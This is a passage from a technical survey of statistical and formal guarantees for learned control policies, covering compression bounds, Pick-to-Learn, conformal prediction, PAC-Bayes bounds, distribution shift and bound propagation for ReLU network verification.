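For k = N, the bound is 1 and therefore vacuous. The equation is easier to read in terms of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Tossed N times, it satisfies

N·ε·P(exactly k heads) = δ·P(more than k heads).

A few lines of code solve this by bisection. For N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Scenarios selected (k) | Bound for any rule | Bound for preferent rules |
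|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.65% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% |
| 300 | 59.2% | 38.6% |

A convex program with 20 variables has a bound of 4.8% at the same N and δ. Giving up convexity therefore loosens the bound only slightly, as long as the policy depends on few scenarios.

The equation does not include the number of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights and one with ten million have the same 5.5% bound if 20 of the 1,000 scenarios determine the result. Network size can affect the bound only by changing how many scenarios it takes to train a policy that works on the rest.

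### A counting proof, and why the bound cannot improve

The original proof used an infinite-dimensional linear program. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) replace the linear program with elementary counting in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*. The proof here rearranges their steps slightly.

Let D_m be the first m samples and write ε_k for ε(k,N,δ). Define p(k,m) as the probability that the function selects exactly the first k samples from D_m and that φ is greater than ε_k. The samples are independent and identically distributed, so any other k of them are equally likely to be the selected ones. The probability that the bound fails on the full dataset is therefore

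P(fail) = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} C(N,k) p(k,N).

The proof combines two facts. One is that Σ_k C(m,k) p(k,m) ≤ 1 for every m, since this sum is itself a probability. The other comes from preference:

p(k,m+1) ≤ (1−ε_k) p(k,m).

If the function selects D_k from m+1 samples, preference implies that it had already selected D_k from the first m. When φ exceeds ε_k, a new sample leaves the selection unchanged with probability below 1−ε_k.

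Applying the second fact N−m times gives p(k,m) ≥ p(k,N)(1−ε_k)^(m−N). Substituting this into the first fact and adding up the results for m = 0 to N−1 gives

N ≥ Σ_k p(k,N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m,k)(1−ε_k)^(m−N).

The equation for ε_k makes the inner sum equal to (N/δ)·C(N,k). The right side is then (N/δ)·P(fail), so P(fail) ≤ δ. This argument assumes that no two samples are identical. Paccagnan and Tirlea handle repeated samples, such as those of the ten-state network, by attaching a random number to each sample.

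They also show that the bound is tight. The function in their example takes N numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1], sorts them in ascending order, and compares the first with ε₀ + η, the second with ε₁ + η and so on, where η is a tiny positive number. It selects numbers in that order until one exceeds its threshold. If it stops after k < N numbers, a fresh draw changes the selection with probability ε_k + η (or 1, if that is smaller), which is just above the bound. As η shrinks to zero, the probability of stopping early, and so of exceeding the bound, approaches δ, the most the theorem allows.

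Lowering the whole curve requires an assumption beyond preference. But the example is extreme, because with probability close to 1−δ the function selects all N numbers and the bound is vacuous. The result does not rule out better bounds for particular training methods.

### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary neural network training does not compress its data. Gradient descent on the average cost uses every scenario, and leaving one out usually changes the final weights at least slightly. The only subset guaranteed to reproduce the weights is then the full dataset, and the bound is 1. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, solve this with an outer loop that can surround any training procedure. The engineer supplies the procedure, a requirement to certify, a measure of how badly a policy violates it, and an initial policy. The loop then works as follows:

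1. Start with an empty list T and the initial policy.
2. Run the current policy on every scenario outside T. If it meets the requirement on all of them, go to step 6.
3. Otherwise, find the scenario outside T that the policy violates most severely.
4. Add that scenario to T.
5. Train a new policy on T alone, then go back to step 2.
6. Return the current policy and T.

In the ten-state network, with θ = 1 as the initial policy and 1,000 sampled states, the action is wrong only in state 1, so the loop adds a copy of state 1 to T. Training then returns θ = 1.6, which is wrong only in state 2. Each round adds the next state. After ten rounds, θ is 10.6 and the loop stops with k = 10.

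The loop is preferent for any training procedure. Suppose that it selects z₁, …, z_k in that order and stops, and that we then delete some scenarios it did not select and run the loop again. The initial policy is the same, and z₁ is still the scenario on which it violates the requirement most severely, because z₁ was the worst in a larger set. T is therefore the same after the first round, so training returns the same policy and the loop selects z₂ next. After k rounds the loop has the same final policy as before. That policy already met the requirement on every unselected scenario, including those that remain, so the loop stops with the same T.

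The risk is also no larger than the probability of change. If the final policy violates a fresh scenario, running the loop on T plus that scenario changes the selection, because the loop either picks the new scenario along the way or reaches the final policy, finds the violation and continues. The bound ε(k,N,δ) therefore applies to the final policy with k equal to the length of T.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on whether training reached an optimum. The new policy must depend only on T and on choices made beforehand, so the engineer has to fix any random seeds in advance. Each round can start from the previous round's weights, because T and its order determine those weights too. Any scenarios the engineer uses to train the initial policy don't count toward N.

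The final policy does not have to satisfy the scenarios in T, because step 2 checks only the others. If training never changes the policy, the loop collects every scenario that the initial policy violates. The theorem still holds, and k is the number of those scenarios.

Paccagnan and colleagues extend the method to loops that stop early. If the final policy still violates some scenarios outside T, the engineer adds their number to k. An engineer who tries ten training methods and keeps the best can also apply the bound by using δ/10 for each. At N = 1,000 and k = 20, this raises the bound from 5.5% to 5.8%.

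### Control experiments

In the experiment by Paccagnan and colleagues most relevant to neural policies, two simulated robots must pass through a narrow opening without hitting each other or the obstacles. Each robot is a point mass with nonlinear friction. The only uncertainty is in the starting positions, which follow normal distributions. A neural network controls both robots, and its architecture ensures that the closed loop is stable. Training minimizes a cost that penalizes control effort, distance from the target and collisions. The certified requirement is a total cost of at most 50, with δ = 0.01.

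The experiment compares the risk bound with the measured risk, averaged over 100 trials, as the dataset grows. An earlier paper introduced the benchmark without a risk bound, probably because its method, PAC-Bayes, required too much computation at this scale. PAC-Bayes methods bound the risk of a policy drawn at random from a distribution, based on how far that distribution moves from one fixed before training. The experiment shows that Pick-to-Learn can certify a neural policy in practice, but it covers only one simulated task, with uncertain starting positions and no disturbances. The certificate also applies to the total cost, not to collisions specifically.

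The same paper compares the two methods on a smaller problem, x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.1u + w, with a policy u = θ₁x + θ₂ and a cost limit of 4. With 128 disturbance sequences, Pick-to-Learn gives a risk bound of 29.4% for a measured risk of 16.4%, and PAC-Bayes gives a bound of 35.3% for a measured risk of 17.9%, all averaged over 10,000 repetitions. Both bounds are informative, but with so little data even the tighter one is nearly twice the measured risk.

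In a third experiment, a drone with six state variables must reach a target region in gusty wind while avoiding unsafe areas. The comparison method builds a finite-state model from the data, with error margins wide enough to contain the true system with high confidence, and finds a policy that works for the whole model. Pick-to-Learn uses the same kind of model only to propose policies, so its margins can be much narrower without affecting the guarantee. From 50 disturbance trajectories, Pick-to-Learn guarantees an average success probability above 64%, against 38% for the comparison method. A guaranteed success rate of 64% is still too low for flight, but the improvement comes only from using the compression bound instead of the model to prove the guarantee.

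Another experiment applies Pick-to-Learn to a problem without a policy, estimating where a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, will be after 100 time units. From 2,000 samples, with 200 set aside for the initial estimate, the method produces a region that misses a new end state with probability at most 3.4% on average. By the equation above, this corresponds to selecting about 37 of the other 1,800 samples. The region's median area is 0.36, compared with 0.41 for both a held-out test set and conformal prediction, which also reserves part of the data to calibrate its bound. Pick-to-Learn gives a smaller region because it can use nearly all the data both to shape the region and to certify it.

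The last experiment shows that requiring a convex problem can worsen performance. It seeks one linear gain K that limits the average effect of noise on a plant with uncertain coefficients. The change of variables from the first section makes this problem convex only if a single Lyapunov matrix P works for every sampled plant, because separate matrices would produce a different gain for each plant. Paccagnan and colleagues keep the separate matrices, use a solver that may stop at a local optimum, and certify the result with Pick-to-Learn. They draw 10,000 plants from each of two benchmark systems and gradually widen the uncertainty. The convex design performs worse throughout, and beyond a certain width it finds no solution, while the nonconvex design still keeps the measure of average noise effect well below 1.

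*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a spacecraft's powered descent under uncertain gravity. The policy is a planned sequence of thrusts plus linear feedback, not a neural network. A convex optimizer designs it to fail at most 5% of the time in a simplified linear model. The loop then runs the policy in a more detailed simulator, selects the worst failure, tightens the limits in the simplified model and solves the problem again.

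After 600 simulated descents, Pick-to-Learn certifies a failure probability of at most 4.9% with δ = 10⁻³. In 1,000 new simulations, the certified policy fails 3.1% of the time. The original policy from the simplified model fails 9.6% of the time, almost twice its design limit. Pick-to-Learn therefore improves the policy as well as certifying it.

The stated confidence of 99.9% looks slightly too high. Kong and colleagues add 100 descents at a time and stop at the first stage where the bound falls below 5%, which is the sixth. Because the stopping stage depends on the data, the guarantee has to cover every stage at which the procedure could have stopped, although they argue that each stage's guarantee stands on its own and needs no correction. Correcting for six stages lowers the confidence to 99.4%. Keeping it at 99.9% would instead raise the bound to about 5.4%, just above the target.

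### Large subsets, hidden support and rare failures

The bound is always larger than k/N, so it is useful only when the policy depends on a small fraction of the data. At k = 300 and N = 1,000, it is 38.6%. If the network learns to handle each selected scenario without improving on the others, the training loop will keep adding scenarios until the bound is useless. The theorem does not rule this out, and the engineer finds out only after training. The initial policy and the measure of violation severity both affect how fast the loop finishes.

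The loop also requires repeated training, with 20 training runs and about 21,000 simulations when k = 20 and N = 1,000. This is easy for a small controller but impractical for a network that takes weeks to train. Starting each run from the previous weights reduces the computation. Adding several scenarios per round also reduces it, and similar guarantees hold in that case.

Without such a loop, finding a small subset after training can take even more computation. In a convex program, the scenarios that matter are usually the *active* ones, whose constraints hold with equality at the solution, so they are easy to find. In a nonconvex program, inactive scenarios can matter too. At θ = 10.6 in the ten-state example, only the constraint for state 10 is active, yet training needs the other nine states to reach that solution.

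The general method for finding such a subset is to remove scenarios one at a time, solve the problem again after each removal, and restore the scenario if the answer changes. This requires solving the problem N more times. It may not find the smallest subset, but the bound is valid for any subset that reproduces the answer.

Gallo and colleagues measured computation time on a power-grid problem with four generators and 480 decision variables, 384 of them binary, using historical demand data from Spain. The one-at-a-time search took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. Their shortcut took half a millisecond and gave bounds that were the same or only slightly looser.

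The shortcut works when the uncertainty enters the constraints additively, in the form g(x) ≤ b(ξ), where x is the decision and ξ the scenario. Each of the q constraints then depends only on the scenario with the smallest value of b, so at most q scenarios define the feasible region. The risk of any feasible solution, optimal or not, is at most that of a convex program with q variables, so the engineer can again compute the sample size in advance. In the power-grid problem, q is 24, one constraint for each hour of the day, and a 10% risk at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires 533 scenarios. In 100 runs, a version that collects data in stages never needed more than 376 scenarios.

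With a neural feedback policy, the constraint generally no longer separates into one part for the decision and another for the scenario. Past disturbances change the state, which is the network's input, so the action depends on the weights and the disturbances together. The shortcut could still apply to a sequence of actions planned in advance for a linear plant with additive disturbances, even if the action set is nonconvex.

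Very small risks are also impractical to certify because they require too many simulations. Even when the initial policy passes every scenario and k is zero, the bound at δ = 10⁻⁶ is about 16.6/N. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes about 16.6 million independent simulations with no failures. A better compression scheme could not reduce this number much. An event with probability 1/N is absent from N independent draws about 37% of the time, so no method that relies only on those draws, including a held-out test set, can rule it out with high confidence.

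## Held-out tests, conformal prediction and the data they assume

A compression bound depends on how many training scenarios shaped the policy. An engineer who can draw new scenarios after training doesn't need that number, because the frozen policy cannot have learned from the new scenarios. Testing the policy on them is called a held-out test, and it gives the simplest guarantee that works for every policy.

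Suppose the frozen policy has risk V. It fails each fresh, independent scenario with probability V, so the number of failures behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the policy fails k of n scenarios, then with confidence 1−δ its risk is at most the ε that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n,j) εʲ (1−ε)^{n−j} = δ.

At that ε, a result at least as good as the observed one has probability δ, and at any higher risk it is less likely. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives this theorem for estimated sets of reachable states, but the argument applies to any pass/fail test. With no failures, the solution is ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is about 1.4% for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One failure raises the bound to 1.7%, and ten raise it to 3.4%.

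As with compression bounds, the number of weights doesn't matter, so a linear gain and a large network get the same 1.4%. The only condition on the policy is that the engineer fixes it independently of the test samples. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) imposes the same condition on the sets it certifies. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, extend the approach from pass-or-fail results to costs. They bound the expected cost and the conditional value at risk from a finite set of simulated runs, whatever method produced the policy.

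These guarantees require data that the engineer cannot use for training, which matters most on hardware. Twenty successes in twenty trials show only that the failure probability is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a tighter version of the binomial bound to draw stronger conclusions from a few trials. It applies the bound to neural policies that imitate demonstrations, including one that controls a real robot from camera images in new environments.

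### Rare failures

When no trial fails, certifying a small risk ε with confidence 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε trials. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 13.8 million trials, somewhat fewer than a compression bound requires. At 95% confidence, it is still 3 million. If each trial takes an hour, 13.8 million trials take almost 1,600 years of operation.

A policy must also be much safer than the certified level to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true risk of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the allowed risk, has only about a 25% chance of completing 13.8 million trials without a failure.

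A simulator can run millions of trials in parallel, but the resulting bound applies only to the risk in the simulator. Real trials are not an option if even one failure is unacceptable. Even a risk of one in a million per run allows an average of one failure a day in a fleet that makes a million runs daily. Certifying much smaller risks requires information that the test runs do not contain, such as a model of the plant and a proof about it.

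### Conformal prediction certifies a threshold

A held-out test starts from a fixed requirement and bounds the probability of violating it. *Split conformal prediction* works the other way round: the engineer chooses the probability and gets a threshold. Each run of the frozen policy receives a score, such as the largest |x| that the running example reaches in 50 steps. The engineer sorts the scores of n calibration runs, which played no part in training, and takes as the threshold C the p-th smallest, where

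p = ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉.

A new run's score is then at most C with probability at least 1−ε. The proof is by symmetry. The new score and the n old ones come from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to take any rank among the n+1 and is one of the p smallest with probability at least p/(n+1). *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), adds that the probability exceeds 1−ε by at most 1/(n+1) when the scores are continuous.

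This probability averages over the calibration data as well as the new run. Nineteen runs are therefore enough for ε = 5%, with the largest score as the threshold, but an unlucky set of nineteen gives a threshold that future runs exceed far more than 5% of the time. Setting a separate confidence level for the calibration data requires the binomial formula again. With 1,000 runs, the threshold for an average failure rate of 5% guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 8.9% at δ = 10⁻⁶.

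*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to steer vehicles around pedestrians. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' paths, and the score is the prediction error. At each step, a planner looks for a route whose distance from the predicted positions is at least the conformal threshold plus a safety distance. Each of the T time steps gets a failure probability of ε/T so that the guarantee covers all of them together. The guarantee requires the planner to find an acceptable route at every step. The route does not have to be optimal, so the guarantee can hold even when the planning problem is nonconvex.

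With 2,000 calibration trajectories and ε = 5% over 20 steps, the predicted regions contained the true paths in 498 of 500 test cases. In a driving simulator, the car violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The theorem does not strictly cover the driving experiment, because Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest of several thresholds and allowed the planner to relax the safety constraint. However, if they fixed the design before those 100 runs, the runs are a held-out test, and one failure in 100 means the risk of a violation is at most 4.7% with 95% confidence.

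### PAC-Bayes bounds certify a randomized policy

PAC-Bayes bounds, which the previous section compared with Pick-to-Learn, do not require held-out data. Let P₀ be the distribution over policies that the engineer fixes before training, and P the one that the engineer chooses after seeing N scenarios. For costs between 0 and 1, the following holds with confidence 1−δ for every P at once:

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

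C(P) is the expected cost on new scenarios, Ĉ(P) is the average cost on the N training scenarios, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P₀. If P and P₀ are normal distributions with the same spread, moving the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds ½ to KL. Moving 10,000 weights that far adds 5,000, which makes the bound vacuous with 1,000 training scenarios, though with a million the square-root term is only about 0.05.

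In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) apply a sharper form of this bound to a simulated robot that drives between randomly placed cylinders. They first choose a distribution over 50 simple steering rules by solving a convex problem. With 100 training environments, they guarantee a collision probability of at most 17.8% at δ = 0.01, and the measured value is 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the bound falls to 9.6% and the measured value to 8.3%.

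They then train ten continuous steering parameters by gradient descent on 100 environments. The policy improves to a measured collision probability of about 7.5%, but the guaranteed upper bound loosens to 22.4%. For a robot arm controlled by a neural network, training on 2,000 objects gives a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% at grasping new ones. Training adjusts only the network's last three layers, and the earlier layers keep weights from an image-recognition network.

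These guarantees cover the average over policies drawn from P. An average collision probability of 17.8% would allow 17.8% of the drawn policies to collide every time. An engineer who wants to deploy a single network needs a different version of the bound or a held-out test of that network.

### When the environment drifts

All of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the distribution that produced the data. One way to relax this assumption is to limit how much the distribution can change. If no event's probability changes by more than d, a policy with risk ε has risk at most ε + d after the change. For a risk of 10⁻⁶, this bound helps only if the engineer can limit d to about 10⁻⁶.

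Limiting the drift by KL divergence gives a different bound. Majumdar and colleagues train the robot among mostly small obstacles, then increase the average radius by 0.11 metres, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.0819. From 5,000 environments, they guarantee a collision probability of at most 19.7% for any shift of that size, compared with 7.0% without a shift. The measured probability after the shift is 8.2%. Training on 5,000 environments from the new distribution instead lowers the bound to 11.0%, so fresh data gives a much tighter bound than allowing for any shift of that size. They could calculate the divergence because they designed both distributions, but an engineer working outside a simulation usually cannot calculate it.

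The same allowance is far more damaging when failures are rare. A KL divergence of 0.0819 can raise the risk of failure from one in a million to about 1%, because moving a small amount of probability onto the failures barely changes the distribution as a whole.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* does not need a limit on the drift. It adjusts the target failure rate after every observation:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t).

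Here m_t is 1 if the last threshold failed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After a failure, the target falls and the next threshold becomes more conservative. Over time, the average failure rate approaches ε even if the environment keeps changing. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such thresholds to keep a planner away from moving agents.

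The method guarantees only the long-run average failure rate. Failures can cluster in the hours after a sudden change, and the method has to observe failures before it can correct for them, which doesn't help if the first one is catastrophic. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal prediction with a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar situations, so its safety guarantee depends partly on proving that the fallback is safe.

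### When the policy changes the data it meets

The policy itself can also shift the distribution. If an engineer records how pedestrians walk around a cautious car and uses the data to design a bolder one, pedestrians may react differently to the new car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away more strongly as the car gets closer. The car starts with a wide safety radius, records the pedestrian's deviations from a predicted path, calculates a new radius from them and plans again. The radius should contain the deviation 90% of the time. If the car uses the latest conformal threshold without adjusting it, coverage drops to near zero in the early rounds, because the threshold was calculated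 from a pedestrian reacting to a more distant car. Low coverage means the predictions are wrong, but the car may still avoid the pedestrian.

Their repair adds a margin for the change in policy. If q is the latest threshold, the new radius r must satisfy

r ≥ q + β‖π_new − π_old‖,

where β limits how strongly a change in the car's actions can alter the pedestrian's path. Coverage then stays at the 90% target, and the radius settles near 0.78. A method that calibrates once and ignores the reaction uses about 0.54, but its coverage collapses.

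The margin can be large after a big change. In a second experiment, with quadcopters, the measured threshold is about 1.31 metres, but the first update reduces the radius only from 8 to 3.82 metres. The radius eventually settles near 1 metre, although the sensitivity value of 0.6 exceeds the limit of one third in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' convergence proof. All the methods compared in this experiment avoid collisions, since the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid them.

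Convexity matters again in this repair. To calculate the margin before planning, the engineer needs a limit on how much the policy can change when the radius does. The paper proves such a limit for convex planning problems with a unique, well-behaved solution, but retraining a neural network after a small change in the radius could produce a very different policy. A slower version of the method searches for a radius that covers the policy change that radius causes. It doesn't need the limit, but it still requires β.

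In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) study the same feedback for scenario programs. Let P_θ be the distribution of scenarios when policy θ is in use. They look for a self-consistent policy θ*, which minimizes the objective among policies whose risk is at most ε under P_θ*. Their algorithm deploys a policy, draws fresh scenarios from the environment's response, solves the scenario program to get the next policy, and repeats.

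At each round, the convex scenario theorem gives a bound ε on the new policy's risk under the distribution that the old policy produced. If changing the policy by a distance r changes the violation probability by at most Lr, the risk after deployment is at most ε + Lr. The Lr term goes to zero as successive policies converge, but the proof of convergence requires a strongly convex cost, convex constraints and a policy whose effect on its environment is weak enough.

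The paper's more general proof that a self-consistent policy exists also has a gap. It uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best responses to be convex. The stated assumptions don't ensure this, because a chance constraint can make the set nonconvex.

For a neural policy, convergence therefore remains unproven, but the engineer can freeze each new policy, deploy it under supervision and test it on the data it produces. Every update then requires a new dataset, and each new policy has to run without a certificate while that data is collected. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several alternatives give weaker guarantees, such as coverage that holds only after convergence or only as a long-run average.

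### When the test set guides the design

Once test results influence the policy, the test set is no longer independent of it. How much this weakens the bound depends on how much information reaches the designer, and we can account for it with the earlier counting argument for a fixed list of policies. If the results can lead to at most M different final policies, replacing δ with δ/M in the binomial formula gives a bound that holds for all of them. The following bounds assume that the final policy passes all 1,000 tests, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

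| How the engineer uses the tests | Risk bound |
|---|---|
| Tests one frozen policy | 1.4% |
| Picks the best of 1,000 policies fixed in advance | 2.1% |
| Redesigns ten times, seeing only the number of failures each time | 8.0% |
| Redesigns once, seeing which runs failed | 51% |
| Redesigns ten times, testing each new policy on 1,000 fresh runs | 1.6% |

Choosing a policy from a fixed list loosens the risk bound only a little, because the correction grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Seeing which runs failed loosens it much more, because 1,000 runs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of failure, and each could lead to a different policy. The 51% is an upper bound, and the true risk may be much lower, but this argument does not prove that it is. Testing on fresh data is the better solution when it is available. Another is Pick-to-Learn, which uses the failures in training and corrects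 the bound only for the scenarios it selects.

Even the choice of how to split the data can weaken the guarantee. In their comparison on the Duffing oscillator, Paccagnan and colleagues ran conformal prediction with nine different splits and kept the best result, which they note lowers the confidence from 99% to 91%.

### When an adversary chooses the case

A policy's average failure rate on random cases is a poor guide to how it will handle a case that someone selects because it is harmful. If a policy fails on 1.4% of cases, an attacker who can draw 50 cases from the usual distribution and use the worst will cause a failure about half the time. An attacker who can search directly for a failure may need far fewer attempts.

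A probabilistic guarantee can still hold against an attacker with limited power. Suppose the attacker can alter a randomly drawn case by at most a distance ρ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Raising the conformal threshold from C to C + Lρ then restores the guarantee. In the running example, an attacker who shifts the starting state by 0.1 can raise the largest |x| by at most 0.1, so the threshold needs to rise by only 0.1. For a neural policy, L may be large or hard to calculate, and the resulting threshold may be too high to exclude anything.

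Zhu and Han instead treat attackers as part of an environment that responds to the policy. Their example is a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its safeguards. They retrain the filter on new attacks after each deployment until the filter and the attacks reach an equilibrium. The new samples contain only attacks already in use, so they provide no protection against an attacker who finds a different one. Protecting against an attacker who can choose any input requires a worst-case guarantee.

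### Why reinforcement learning is more exposed

None of these failures depends on whether the policy is a linear gain or a network. Even the convex scenario theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and convexity does not preserve its guarantee if that assumption is false.

These problems may arise more often in reinforcement learning because of how engineers use it. They usually train in a simulator, since learning by trial and error is dangerous on real equipment, and training can reward behaviour that works only because the simulator is inaccurate. They also tend to train and evaluate policies many times, which makes them more likely to reuse the same tests, whereas a linear-quadratic design can come from a single calculation. If learning continues after deployment, every update creates a policy that the earlier tests did not cover.

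*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses repeated updates. Its method trains each candidate policy in simulation, freezes it, and tests it on data from the policy already in operation. To estimate how the candidate would have performed, the method weights each recorded cost by the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded actions divided by the current policy's probability of choosing them. The simulator's accuracy affects how much real data the test requires, but not whether the guarantee holds.

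This reweighting requires policies that choose actions at random, with enough overlap between the old and new ones. The ratios at each step multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps produces a weight of almost 14,000. The method therefore keeps each candidate close to the current policy and assumes a known upper limit on the weights.

Testing every update with the same δ eventually makes the overall guarantee vacuous, because the allowed error probabilities add up. At δ = 1%, they reach 100% after a hundred tests. The simplest version of Tangri and Calliess's repair gives test k, counting from zero, an error allowance of α/((k+1)(k+2)), so that the total over an unlimited sequence is α. For a failure-free binomial test at α = 7.5%, the hundredth policy would need about 3.6 times as many trials as the first. Their full method reduces the number of extra trials by passing each successful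 test's allowance on to later tests.

They compare the method with three others on three simulated tasks, using training simulators that are deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 training runs per task, the method kept the share of runs with an unsafe deployment within its 10% limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. The guarantee covers expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare, severe failure. It also assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed. If they drift, the operating policy may become unsafe too, and the data it has collected no longer describes the environment in which the candidate will run.

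## Bounding what a neural network can output

Every worst-case proof about a neural policy depends on whether the network's outputs stay within given limits for all inputs in a given box. The box might contain every state in which the plant is supposed to operate.

The largest action a linear policy can output over a box of inputs is easy to compute. Each action is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum. For u = −0.7x on [−1, 1], the largest action is 0.7, at x = −1. If the inputs lie in a general polytope, finding the largest action is a linear program, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently even with thousands of variables.

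### Why ReLU networks are harder

A ReLU neuron is *on* when its input is positive and *off* otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polytope. A verifier could therefore solve one linear program per pattern and take the worst result, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The two-neuron policy of the running example has four. ACAS Xu is a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Most of these never occur for any input, but the verifier would still have to find out which ones do.

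Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless P = NP. The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark built on the same idea. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for one variable. The clause above can become the neuron

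ReLU(1 − x_A − x_B − (1 − x_C)),

which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these terms zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 random formulas in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables each.

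### Two lines around each neuron

The simplest way to avoid enumerating patterns is to push intervals through the network. In the running example without disturbance, the next state is

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

For x in [−1, 1], the first term lies in [−1.2, 1.2], the second in [−0.7, 0] and the third in [0, 0.7]. Adding the endpoints gives x⁺ in [−1.9, 1.9]. The network computes −0.7x, so x⁺ = 0.5x and the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. ReLU does not cause this error. Plain interval arithmetic gives the same [−1.9, 1.9] for the linear policy, because it treats the x in 1.2x and the x in −0.7x as if they could take different values.

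*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of x. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method for control engineers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ and m. If ℓ ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If m ≤ 0, it is always off and the output is zero. Neither case needs any approximation. Otherwise, the method encloses the neuron between two lines:

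αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − ℓ)/(m − ℓ).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The method then works backward from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. In the running example, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. ReLU(x) has the coefficient −0.7 and becomes αx. ReLU(−x) has the coefficient 0.7 and becomes (1 − x)/2. The result is

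x⁺ ≤ (0.85 − 0.7α)x + 0.35.

With α = ½, the right side is 0.5x + 0.35, which is at most 0.85 on the box. The lower bound is −0.85 by symmetry. These bounds are less than half as wide as those from plain intervals, because the method combines the copies of x before substituting the range of x.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats this replacement layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Running it on the part of the network that feeds a neuron gives that neuron's limits ℓ and m. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and it works for any operation that fits between two linear functions, including multiplication, sine and the smooth activations that many controllers use. An engineer can therefore include the plant's equations in the same calculation.

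The bound is sound for any network architecture or training, because every replacement is an inequality that holds throughout the box, and so the final inequality holds there too. The proof still uses convexity, but of the region between the two lines rather than of the network. That region contains the ReLU curve, and its area reflects how much precision the approximation loses.

The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. The "α" in the tool's name refers to optimizing the slopes by gradient ascent instead of fixing them in advance. In the running example, setting α = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.15x + 0.35, which is at most 0.5, the exact answer.

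| Method | Proven range of x⁺ |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1.9, 1.9] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [−1.2, 1.2] |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ | [−0.85, 0.85] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Linear bounds with any α, box split at zero | [−0.5, 0.5] |

Choosing better slopes cannot always make the bounds exact. For a network with one hidden layer, finding the best slopes is a convex problem, so if the resulting bounds were always exact, we could solve 3-SAT efficiently by encoding it as a network, which is impossible unless P = NP.

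### Splitting the box

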